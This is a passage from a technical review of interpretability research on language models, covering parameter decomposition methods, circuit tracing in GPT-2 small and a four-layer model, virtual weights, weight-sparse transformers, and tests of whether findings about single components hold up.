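The transcoders had apparently learned to correct for one another's errors, so they worked well only in the setting they were trained for. VPD is less able to do this because it runs a subset of the original weights through the original nonlinear functions.

VPD also avoided feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than before. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. Of the features in a transcoder with a dictionary of about 4,000, 57 percent matched more than one feature in a dictionary of about 32,000. When the smallest VPD run was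 compared with the largest in the same way, 2.7 percent of subcomponents had more than one match.

### Subcomponents that span attention heads

Choosing a single head as the part to study assumes that the head does its work alone. VPD doesn't make this assumption, because it decomposes the query matrix of a whole layer, with the heads stacked on top of one another. Each subcomponent reads one direction of the residual stream, and its write vector has a separate block of entries for each head. Let $u_c^h$ be the block for head $h$. The attention score between positions $m$ and $n$ is then a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents,

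$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c^\top x_m)\,\big(u_c^{h\top} R_{m-n}\, u_{c'}^h\big)\,(v_{c'}^\top x_n),$$

where $R_{m-n}$ is the rotary encoding's rotation. The two outer factors measure how strongly the tokens activate the subcomponents, and the middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance.

In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, each spanning more than one head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent were important on more than 96 percent of tokens, and their middle factor was largest at short distances in several heads. Removing this query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other had no visible effect on that attention. An analysis of single heads would have identified one "previous-token head" and missed the other heads' contribution.

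The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the boundaries of phrases, at short range in some heads and at long range in one. A more localised pair, which acts mostly in one head and partly in a second, combines a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" with a key subcomponent for "it". This pair crudely detects phrases like "it is" and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

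The best evidence here that heads share a computation is the ablation, in which removing a single subcomponent changed the attention of several heads at once. The spread of the weights across heads is not strong evidence on its own, because VPD's penalties count subcomponents rather than heads. A subcomponent spread over six heads is penalised no more than one confined to a single head.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

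A rank-one piece is easy to edit because it has only one read direction and one write direction. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that were active almost exclusively at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced the write direction of one subcomponent with the direction that raises the score of the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o". A simple rule about colons would not have worked, since most colons are not part of emoticons.

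The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning could do better. Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank changes (LoRA) to the same matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA gave a better trade-off than the edit between predicting "o" and leaving other text unchanged. With only 10, it did better on the tokens around emoticons but worse on text in general. The experiment shows that the interpretation of one subcomponent was accurate enough to guide an edit. But the researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it, and most behaviours probably won't be as easy to isolate.

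### Decomposing only what one kind of text uses

A full decomposition uses most of its computation on behaviour that a particular researcher may not care about. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the subcomponents that a model uses on chosen text. Running an ordinary decomposition on only that text, as Christensen and Riggs had done with individual prompts, leaves the answer underdetermined.

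If the chosen text only ever produces the input $(1,0)$, the matrix from the earlier example, with rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, always outputs $(3,1)$. A subcomponent that reads $(1,0)$ and writes $(3,1)$ gives that output, but so does one that reads $(1,5)$ and writes $(3,1)$, so we cannot tell them apart using the chosen text. They differ on the input $(0,1)$, which occurs only in other text. Removing the first subcomponent from the matrix leaves the correct output, $(1,3)$, unchanged, while removing the second changes it to $(-14,-2)$.

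The solution is to train on ordinary text as well, with the remainder $\Delta$ as a catch-all component. On the chosen text, $\Delta$ must be removable, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the predictions by themselves. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ always stays in place and handles every mechanism that the chosen text doesn't use. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of text but never to $\Delta$. The subcomponent that reads $(1,5)$ would now increase the training loss, because the ordinary input $(0,1)$ activates it strongly, so either removing it changes the prediction or its importance there adds to the penalty.

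On a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose inputs that used three of them and recovered exactly those three. Training took about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

They then applied the method to the 67-million-weight model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, choosing code in CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. This took about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

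Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also used for other text, so deleting them all would affect more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore looked for those that were rarely active outside CSS. One was involved in predicting units such as "px" after numbers, and another was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time damaged predictions on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

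The most precise edits were to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings. The researchers chose two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition produced 248 subcomponents. Some mattered for only one of the two lines, and removing these erased the completions while changing predictions on other text by less than 0.01 nats. A naive decomposition, trained on the two lines alone, also reproduced the completions, but removing any of its subcomponents seriously disrupted other text.

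Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention value matrix and one in an MLP. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". On most other tokens, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1. This is a harder test than removal because the subcomponents are not trained for such swaps. These were the only two pairs they tried, so they did not pick the best of many attempts. But a short memorised sequence is easier to edit than a fact that a model can express in many ways.

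A narrow choice of text also gives coarser pieces. When the researchers decomposed the four-layer model using the same two lines, they found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on those lines. If two mechanisms in the same matrix always act together and with the same strength on the chosen text, the method has no basis for separating them. It can also miss a mechanism that duplicates another, because the catch-all can absorb the copy.

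### Decomposing a single matrix

Instead of restricting the text, a researcher can restrict the decomposition to one matrix and ignore the model's predictions. Cao and colleagues do this with activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). Their subcomponents only have to reproduce the output of the matrix itself:

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\, u_c\, (v_c^\top x), \qquad \text{loss} = \|Wx - \hat y\|^2 + \|h - \hat h\|^2 .$$

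Here $h$ is the residual stream next to the matrix, and $\hat h$ is its reconstruction by an SAE trained at the same time. Each SAE feature is paired with one subcomponent, and the gate $g_c$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. On average, 32 subcomponents are active on each token. The loss does not require the subcomponents to add up to $W$, nor does it require that the inactive ones can be removed in any combination.

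Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models: the first MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder treated as a parameter decomposition. The table gives the scores for the three models in that order.

| Measure | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
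|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (chance is 0.2) | 0.68, 0.62, 0.57 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.60 | 0.37, 0.20, 0.22 |
| Overlap (lower is better) | 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.44, 0.18 |
| Match in meaning (chance is 0) | 1.02, 0.30, 0.61 | 0.94, 0.27, 0.64 | 0.31, −0.02, 0.17 |
| Precision of edits (random edits score 1) | 3.1, 2.7, 6.7 | 3.0, 4.3, 2.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 |

The researchers measured coherence by giving a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and one that activated another, and asking it to pick the odd one out. Overlap is the average share of tokens that two subcomponents have in common. For the last two measures, the researchers trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output. For one, they checked whether a subcomponent was active in the same kinds of text as the SAE feature it affected most. For the other, they deleted the subcomponents with the largest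 estimated effect on a chosen feature and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature.

VPD did badly on the two larger models, but this may not have been a fair test. Cao and colleagues weighted VPD's losses the same way for all three models, but Bushnaq and colleagues advise that the importance penalty and the learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model. The overlap of 0.44 on Gemma suggests that training did not produce distinct subcomponents there. Cao and colleagues tried adjusting the importance penalty automatically during training, without much improvement. They also tried ignoring importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done. This raised VPD's coherence score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, but the scores on Gemma and Qwen stayed near chance, at 0.22 and 0.26.

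### Training on the matrix's output or the model's

Cao and colleagues argue that VPD works poorly in deep models because its training signal must pass back from the final prediction through every later layer. Training on the matrix's own output avoids this and takes much less compute, since the later layers don't need to run. This let them work on a model with 8 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as the largest model that Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed using the final predictions.

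The drawback, which SAEs share, is that a matrix's output may contain a lot that later layers don't use. Suppose the output varies along two directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and later layers use only the second. A decomposition that reproduces the first direction perfectly but omits the second captures 99 percent of the variance, yet it misses everything the model uses. Training on the model's predictions would reveal this mistake immediately. Bushnaq and colleagues give a similar reason for not training VPD to match internal activations. The activations would include interference from superposition that doesn't affect the result.

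The scores from Cao and colleagues can't settle this because none of them tests whether a subcomponent affects the model's predictions. Coherence and overlap depend on when a subcomponent is active, and the other two measures use an SAE at the matrix's own output. The scores therefore suit a method trained on that same output. Cao and colleagues also trained ASPD on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small for a separate study of circuits, and those circuits are a better test of whether the subcomponents matter downstream.

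Training on the predictions also has a weakness. The transcoders in the four-layer model had only the final prediction to match, and they learned to compensate for one another. VPD's ablations guard against this but make training harder. When Cao and colleagues added random ablations to their transcoder, its coherence score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. They still think ablations could make subcomponents easier to edit independently. They didn't try adversarial ablations, which would have required a different architecture.

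Combining the two signals has had modest results so far. Adding the local loss to VPD raised its coherence score slightly on all three models, for example from 0.20 to 0.25 on Gemma, but made edits on GPT-2 less precise. In the four-layer model, VPD already matched the internal activations fairly well without training on them, with an error of 0.41 compared with 0.33 for a version trained on them.

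### Agreement between random seeds

If a model has one correct set of parts, a good method should find it from any random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD and the transcoders with several random seeds. For each direction found in one run, they measured its cosine similarity to the closest match in another run, then averaged the results.

| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
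| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD directions before training | 0.13 |
| Transcoders trained on the predictions | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each MLP's output | 0.81 |

The score for whole subcomponents is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. The most striking difference is between the two kinds of transcoder, which have the same design, but those trained on each MLP's output agreed much more closely. An MLP's output gives 768 numbers to match for every token at every layer, while many different sets of internal pieces can produce the same final prediction.

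Vigouroux and Sharkey found stronger agreement when they decomposed the four-layer model twice using the two lines of Python. The read directions were very similar, and the write directions of the query and key subcomponents were the least consistent. This may be because queries and keys can rotate together to some extent without changing the attention scores. They also decomposed the model separately for each line. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a close match in at least one of the separate decompositions: 18 only in the one for numpy, 19 only in the one for pandas, and 32 in both.

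Different seeds can give different decompositions without any of them being wrong. A matrix that copies its input unchanged, for example, has no preferred directions to split along. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that real networks may also allow a range of decompositions that are all faithful to the model. Agreement isn't proof that a decomposition is right, either. SVD gives the same answer every time when the singular values differ, but it can still mix two mechanisms.

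## Joining the parts into an account of the computation

A decomposition gives a researcher a list of parts, but explaining a prediction also requires knowing which parts feed into which others. The researcher can work out the possible connections from the weights, but has to run the model on text to see which ones it uses.

### Matching write and read directions

Suppose one subcomponent writes along the direction $u_1$ and a later one reads along $v_2$. If the first adds $e_1 u_1$ to the residual stream, the value the second reads changes by $e_1(u_1^\top v_2)$. Even if the dot product is large, the connection has no effect when the first subcomponent is active only in French text and the second only in computer code.

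Cao and colleagues therefore multiply the dot product by a measure of how active the two subcomponents are together. Their interaction score is

$$\mathrm{Interact}(1,2) = \mathbb{E}\big[g_2\, e_1\big]\,\big(u_1^\top v_2\big), \qquad e_1 = g_1\,(v_1^\top x),$$

where each gate $g$ is 1 when its subcomponent is active and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over the tokens of a large text sample.

For example, suppose subcomponent A writes along $(2,1)$, with strengths of 1, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens. Subcomponent B reads along $(3,1)$ and is active on the last two tokens. Subcomponent C reads along $(0.5,1)$ and is active on the first two. The dot product is 7 for A and B and 2 for A and C. But A and B are never active on the same token, so their score is $0 \times 7 = 0$. The score for A and C is $\tfrac{1+2}{4} \times 2 = 1.5$.

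A real connection can also score zero, because the average keeps the sign of $e_1$. If A's strength were 2 on half the tokens and $-2$ on the other half, the average would be zero, even though A would change what C reads by 4 or $-4$ on every token. The score also depends on how a subcomponent is scaled. Doubling its read direction and halving its write direction leaves the subcomponent unchanged but doubles the score of every connection into it. The score is therefore better for ranking the inputs to one subcomponent than for comparing inputs to different ones.

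The score for a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent uses the dot product of their write directions, because neither reads what the other writes.

In one MLP of GPT-2 small, the interaction score links an input subcomponent that is active on names such as NBC, ABC and Fox to an output subcomponent that is active in news writing generally. The MLP seems to map the names of particular broadcasters to the broader topic of news, although the formula for the score leaves out the nonlinear function between the MLP's two matrices.

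### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In 2022, Kevin Wang and four colleagues worked out which attention heads GPT-2 small uses to predict this, but not which weights inside those heads are responsible. Cao and colleagues followed the circuit these heads form, from head to head, using their decomposition of GPT-2 small, which has 6,144 subcomponents for each matrix and 442,368 in total.

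| Head | Where it attends | What its subcomponents write |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | from "went" to the first "John" | this token follows a name |
| Duplicate-token | from the second "John" to the first | this name has appeared before |
| Induction | from the second "John" to "went" | a sequence is repeating |
| S-inhibition (S for the subject, John) | from the final "to" to the second "John" | suppress certain names, promote certain pronouns |
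| Name-mover | from the final "to" to "Mary" | promote female names, suppress male ones |

The previous-token head marks "went" as a token that follows a name. The induction head has a query subcomponent for names and a key subcomponent for tokens that follow names, so it attends from the second "John" to "went". The induction and duplicate-token heads both feed the S-inhibition head's two value subcomponents, which respond to names, and more strongly to repeated ones. The S-inhibition head's output feeds the queries of the name-mover head, which attends to "Mary".

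To check this account, Cao and colleagues used gradients to estimate each subcomponent's effect on the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John". They also tested their interpretations on artificial text. For example, they repeated a sequence of 60 random tokens and looked for subcomponents that were more active on the second copy than on the first. The proposed induction subcomponent ranked fifth among those that read mainly or partly from that head. On similar tests, the proposed duplicate-token subcomponent ranked first for repeated tokens and second for repeated names.

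The most direct check was to delete pairs of query and key subcomponents from the weights and recompute the attention. Deleting the pair in the induction head eliminated its attention to "went", and deleting the pair in the S-inhibition head greatly reduced its attention to the second "John".

These edits show that the subcomponents control where the heads attend, but not that they account for the answer, because Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the edited model still predicted "Mary", or whether the listed subcomponents could produce "Mary" by themselves. They also traced the circuit on only one sentence, using an existing map to decide where to look. Part of the mechanism is clearly missing, since they found no subcomponent specific to "Mary", and one that promotes female names in general could not distinguish between two female names.

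### A pronoun in the four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues traced connections without a known circuit to guide them. After "The princess lost", their 67-million-weight model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are active on even a simple sentence, so the researchers first searched for those that matter for this prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and trained a new set of importances, using random and adversarial masks as in the original decomposition. This left 150 subcomponents.

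To measure the influence of subcomponent $c'$ on a later subcomponent $c$, they multiplied its activation $a_{c'}$ and importance $g_{c'}$ by a gradient:

$$\mathrm{attr}(c' \to c) = \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\; a_{c'}\, g_{c'} .$$

They blocked the gradient from passing through any other subcomponent, so that it measured only the direct effect.

Of the two strongest paths to "her", one begins at "princess", where subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to words associated with women, among other things. The last attention layer carries this information forward to "lost". The key subcomponent involved is active on almost every token, so the model seems to be using its general tendency to attend to the previous token. The other path begins at "lost" and runs through the third layer's MLP, where subcomponents for verbs make object pronouns more likely. The full model's top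 prediction changed to "his" when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the last attention subcomponent on the first path.

They also pruned the model without random or adversarial masks, requiring only that the remaining subcomponents predict "her" when all the others were absent. This left six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to the two strongest paths. The table gives the probability of "her" for each set under each treatment of the other subcomponents.

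| Subcomponents kept | Others removed | Others reduced at random | Others reduced adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, found with adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6, found without them | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

With everything else removed, the six subcomponents still predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because the test also removes the parts that favour other words. Predicting "her" is easier without those parts, so passing this test doesn't show that the six subcomponents are a complete explanation.

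The same problem appeared when the model had to close the bracket in "< u , v >". Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same subcomponents from the pruned circuit, which already excluded everything outside the circuit, left the probability at about 1.

Some of the 150 subcomponents may matter only because adversarial masks can add up harmless interference. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness an explanation needs.

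A similar search on "The prince lost" found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 at the same positions. They included the verb path but not the subcomponents for femaleness. Pruning without adversarial masks again left six, and running the princess sentence with these six gave "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

Even the larger set shows only where information flows, not what function each part computes, and nobody could calculate the model's output from it. Gradients can also understate a connection. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and one subcomponent gives the first token a score advantage of 6.9, which raises that token's share of the attention to 99.9 percent. The softmax is nearly flat at that point, so multiplying the gradient by 6.9 gives an estimated effect of only 0.7 percentage points,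 although removing the subcomponent would lower the first token's share to 50 percent.

### Expanding a one-layer model into virtual weights

Tracing one sentence at a time leaves out connections that the model doesn't use for that sentence. A more ambitious approach is to write out every direct connection in a model and read the result as a description of its behaviour on all text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by researchers at Anthropic, tries this on the one-layer transformer with the misleading connection from "IN" to "utions".

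The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions and four attention heads. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, and added a correction for the transcoder's errors. They then multiplied out the matrices between every pair of units, counting the tokens and positions as 5,120 inputs.

| Connection | Size | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to next-token score | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
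| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to next-token score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to next-token score, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, setting attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

These 331 million virtual weights cannot vary independently, because they all pass through the same 256 dimensions of the residual stream. Changing a token's embedding to remove one virtual weight would change thousands of others. Deleting a single virtual weight therefore doesn't correspond to any edit of the original model.

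The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows how hard the result is to read. After "IN", the model should predict "E", but each of the three routes to the output gives its highest score to a different wrong token: " Mrs" on the direct route, "ely" on the attention route and "ATION" on the MLP route. The model still predicts "E" because all three routes give it a fairly high score. A researcher who looked only at the strongest connection on each route would miss the correct answer.

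### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To separate useful connections from interference, the researchers measured two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, estimated as the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. For a weight $w$ that feeds the score of token $j$ directly,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1-p_j)\big],$$

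where $s$ is the strength of the source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$.

Suppose that one in a thousand tokens is the source token, and that $s$ is 1 at those tokens and 0 elsewhere. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of about $10^{-4}$, which is about 500 times as large even though the weight is half the size.

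Helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when the weight is removed. A weight can be effective and still make predictions worse. For a weight that feeds the score of token $j$, the change in loss on one prediction is

$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\,\mathbf{1}[j \text{ is the right token}].$$

With $s = w = 1$ and $p_j = 0.3$, the first term is $-0.21$, and the second adds 1 whenever token $j$ comes next. If token $j$ comes next 30 percent of the time, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.09 on average, so the weight is helpful. If token $j$ never comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.21.

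The harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" was only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective of those weights led to "T" and the next to "E", both sensible endings in capitals.

The largest weights are sometimes helpful, as they were for a feature for Chinese text, whose largest weights favoured parts of Chinese characters. Another feature responded to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights favoured Arabic script. Sorting its weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list but still left harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones.

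In a sample of 1,111 virtual weights, the most effective were all helpful, while those in the middle range of effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. Training pushes a model to correct errors that change its predictions a lot, but does little to remove errors that barely affect them.

Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by about 0.07. But the remaining 15 percent is about 50 million numbers, 17 times as many as the model's original 2.9 million weights. Keeping only 1 percent, roughly as many as the original model had, damaged the model badly.

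A better measure of importance probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that it would take 2.4 percent of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, to account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 percent to account for 99 percent. They suspect that the tokens and features are the wrong units. For instance, if the model treats all French words alike in some respect, one connection between groups of words could replace thousands between individual words.

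There are signs of the same problem in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights between its features went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connected were never active together. Parameter decomposition also has this problem, since subcomponents communicate through the same crowded residual stream.

### Training models with few connections

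Researchers can train a model to have fewer connections, instead of untangling them after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

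In such a model, two neurons have no direct connection unless one writes to a residual stream dimension that the other reads. The individual dimensions also become meaningful, because rotating the stream would fill the matrices with non-zero weights.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well with every other unit's activation fixed at its average. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

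The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in total to the rest of the network.

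A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. The circuit may therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, since the researchers used their explanation to predict mistakes they had not been looking for.

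Gao and colleagues also found that removing a circuit from the intact model severely harmed performance on the circuit's task. However, their main test replaces everything outside the circuit at once, and the six-subcomponent pronoun circuit passed the same kind of test. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* mentions a replication by Drori, who found that sparse circuits can be small and readable without being faithful to the model's computation.

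*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines whether single weights in these models can be understood without first choosing a task. The researchers set one weight to zero and collected the places where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions describing those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

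To test a function, they restored the weight only where the function was true, then only where it was false. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, the function accounts for 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it where the function is false leaves an increase of 0.0008, those places account for 20 percent. To pass, a function had to be true on no more than half of all tokens and account for at least 75 percent of the effect, and the places where it was false could account for at most 25 percent.

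According to the abstract, 12 to 31 percent of weights in sparse models have such a description. The main results vary more, depending on how strict the test is. The table shows the percentage of non-zero MLP weights that passed on one new sample of text and the percentage that passed reliably across ten samples.

| Model | One new sample | Reliably over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3 | 15.0 |
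| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The gap between sparse and dense models is clear, but the percentages are less certain, because using a different language model to write the functions changed them by up to 30 points. A description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different input weights mattered for numbers with one, two and three digits, a distinction that the neuron's overall activity doesn't show.

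Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best dense models. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

To work around the compute that sparse models require, Gao and colleagues trained one alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They suggest training paired models like these on narrow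 but important behaviours, such as deception, instead of everything a large model can do.

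## Testing whether a finding about one part holds for the whole

A finding about one head or subcomponent usually comes from an experiment that held the rest of the model fixed. Other parts may do the same job or react when that part changes, and the finding may apply only to the text the researcher used. Six tests can reveal these problems.

| Test | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Repeat the experiment on random parts of equal size | any part of that size would give the same result |
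| Remove parts together as well as one at a time | other parts do the same work or offset the removal |
| Use other kinds of text | the result depends on the text |
| Use other random seeds | the result depends on an arbitrary choice in the analysis or in training |
| Measure the side effects of an edit | the part also does other things |
| Write down a prediction before intervening | the explanation was made to fit the result |

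### Random parts of equal size

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so the damage from removing one part means little without a comparison. Suppose removing a chosen subspace does more damage than removing any of 19 random subspaces of the same size. If the chosen subspace were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage. With only five random subspaces, the chance would be 1 in 6.

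Ji and colleagues removed the 24-dimensional bracket subspace from Pythia-1B and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces. They tried only five random subspaces, but none did nearly as much damage. They also tested linear probes that read the open brackets from the activations. Removing the bracket subspace lowered the probes' accuracy by 20 to 34 points, while removing a random subspace lowered it by at most 2.

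Researchers who find a part by searching need to take more care to rule out false alarms. Pythia-1B has 144 heads and MLPs, so about seven would pass a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate even if none were involved in the task. Testing the parts that passed again on new text would remove most of these false alarms.

### Parts that do not add up

Testing parts one at a time can count the same thing twice, as happened with the LLCs of the two weights in the network that computes $w_1 w_2$. A simple example is the loss $K = (u+v)^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are changes to two weights. Each weight alone has an LLC of 1/2. If both can change, the loss stays below $\varepsilon$ in a strip around the line $u + v = 0$. The strip's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the LLC of the pair is also 1/2, which is half the sum of the separate values.

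The sum of the parts' LLCs can also be smaller than the LLC of the whole. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs $a + b - ab$, with both weights trained to 1. If either weight stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of the other, so each weight alone has an LLC of 0. If both weights change, by $u$ and $v$, the squared error is $u^2v^2$, and the LLC of the pair is 1/2.

Ablation has the same problem. Suppose two heads write the values $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and a later layer reads $\min(1, a+b)$. The result is

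$$\min(1, 1+1) = 1, \qquad \min(1, 0+1) = 1, \qquad \min(1, 0+0) = 0$$

with both heads, with one head and with neither. Removing either head changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the signal. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Measuring curvature would not help in this example. Lowering both values by 10 percent gives a sum of 1.8, and the later layer still reads 1. The curvature is therefore zero for each head and for the pair, and only a large joint change reveals what they do. Wolinski (2023) points out in *Gathering and Exploiting Higher-Order Information when Training Large Structured Models* that methods such as K-FAC also leave out many interactions between layers.

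If the later layer read $\min(a, b)$ instead, removing either head would eliminate the whole signal. The effects of removing each head separately would add up to 2, while the effect of removing both together would be 1.

Testing every combination is impractical. The 144 components of Pythia-1B form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so researchers need some reason to test a particular group.

### Eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B

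Ji and colleagues tested the eight heads in the first layer, which all help to process brackets. They measured how far the score of the correct closing bracket exceeded that of a randomly chosen wrong one. The table compares the drop in this margin when they removed all eight heads together with the sum of the drops when they removed each head separately.

| Training step | All eight removed together | Sum of single removals |
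|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 (end) | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing the heads one at a time suggests that they hardly matter, but removing all eight together eliminates about four fifths of the margin. The absolute values of the single effects add up to only 0.46, so cancellation between helpful and harmful heads cannot explain the difference. By the end of training, the two measurements nearly agree, so the heads have become less interchangeable.

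The researchers then tested whether the heads' Fisher traces reflect their importance as a group. They compared changes in the sum of the eight traces from one checkpoint to the next with changes in the effects of ablation, measured by the bracket margin. The correlation was 0.22 for the summed effects of ablating each head alone and 0.03 for the effect of ablating them together, with overlapping error ranges. The first correlation rises to 0.71 if the single ablations are measured by KL divergence, but comparing that figure with 0.03 exaggerates the contrast because the two use different measures.

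They also estimated the LLC of the eight heads together. At the end of training it was 3.90, 5.8 percent below the sum of the separate estimates, 4.14. Theory predicts the direction of this difference, since for a quadratic loss the joint estimate can never exceed the sum. But the gap was only 2.1 percent at step 32,000, when the ablations showed the most redundancy.

The sampling settings probably explain why the gap is only 5.8 percent. With these settings the estimate is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace, and the traces of separate parts always add up exactly to the trace of the whole. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, the quadratic formula with $\tau r^2 = 10$ gives 0.49 for $u$ and $v$ together and 0.95 for the sum of their separate estimates, a gap of 49 percent. With $\tau r^2 = 0.01$ the values are 0.0192 and 0.0196, a gap of 2 percent, although the weights overlap just as much. The 5.8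 percent gap is therefore weak evidence of how much the heads overlap.

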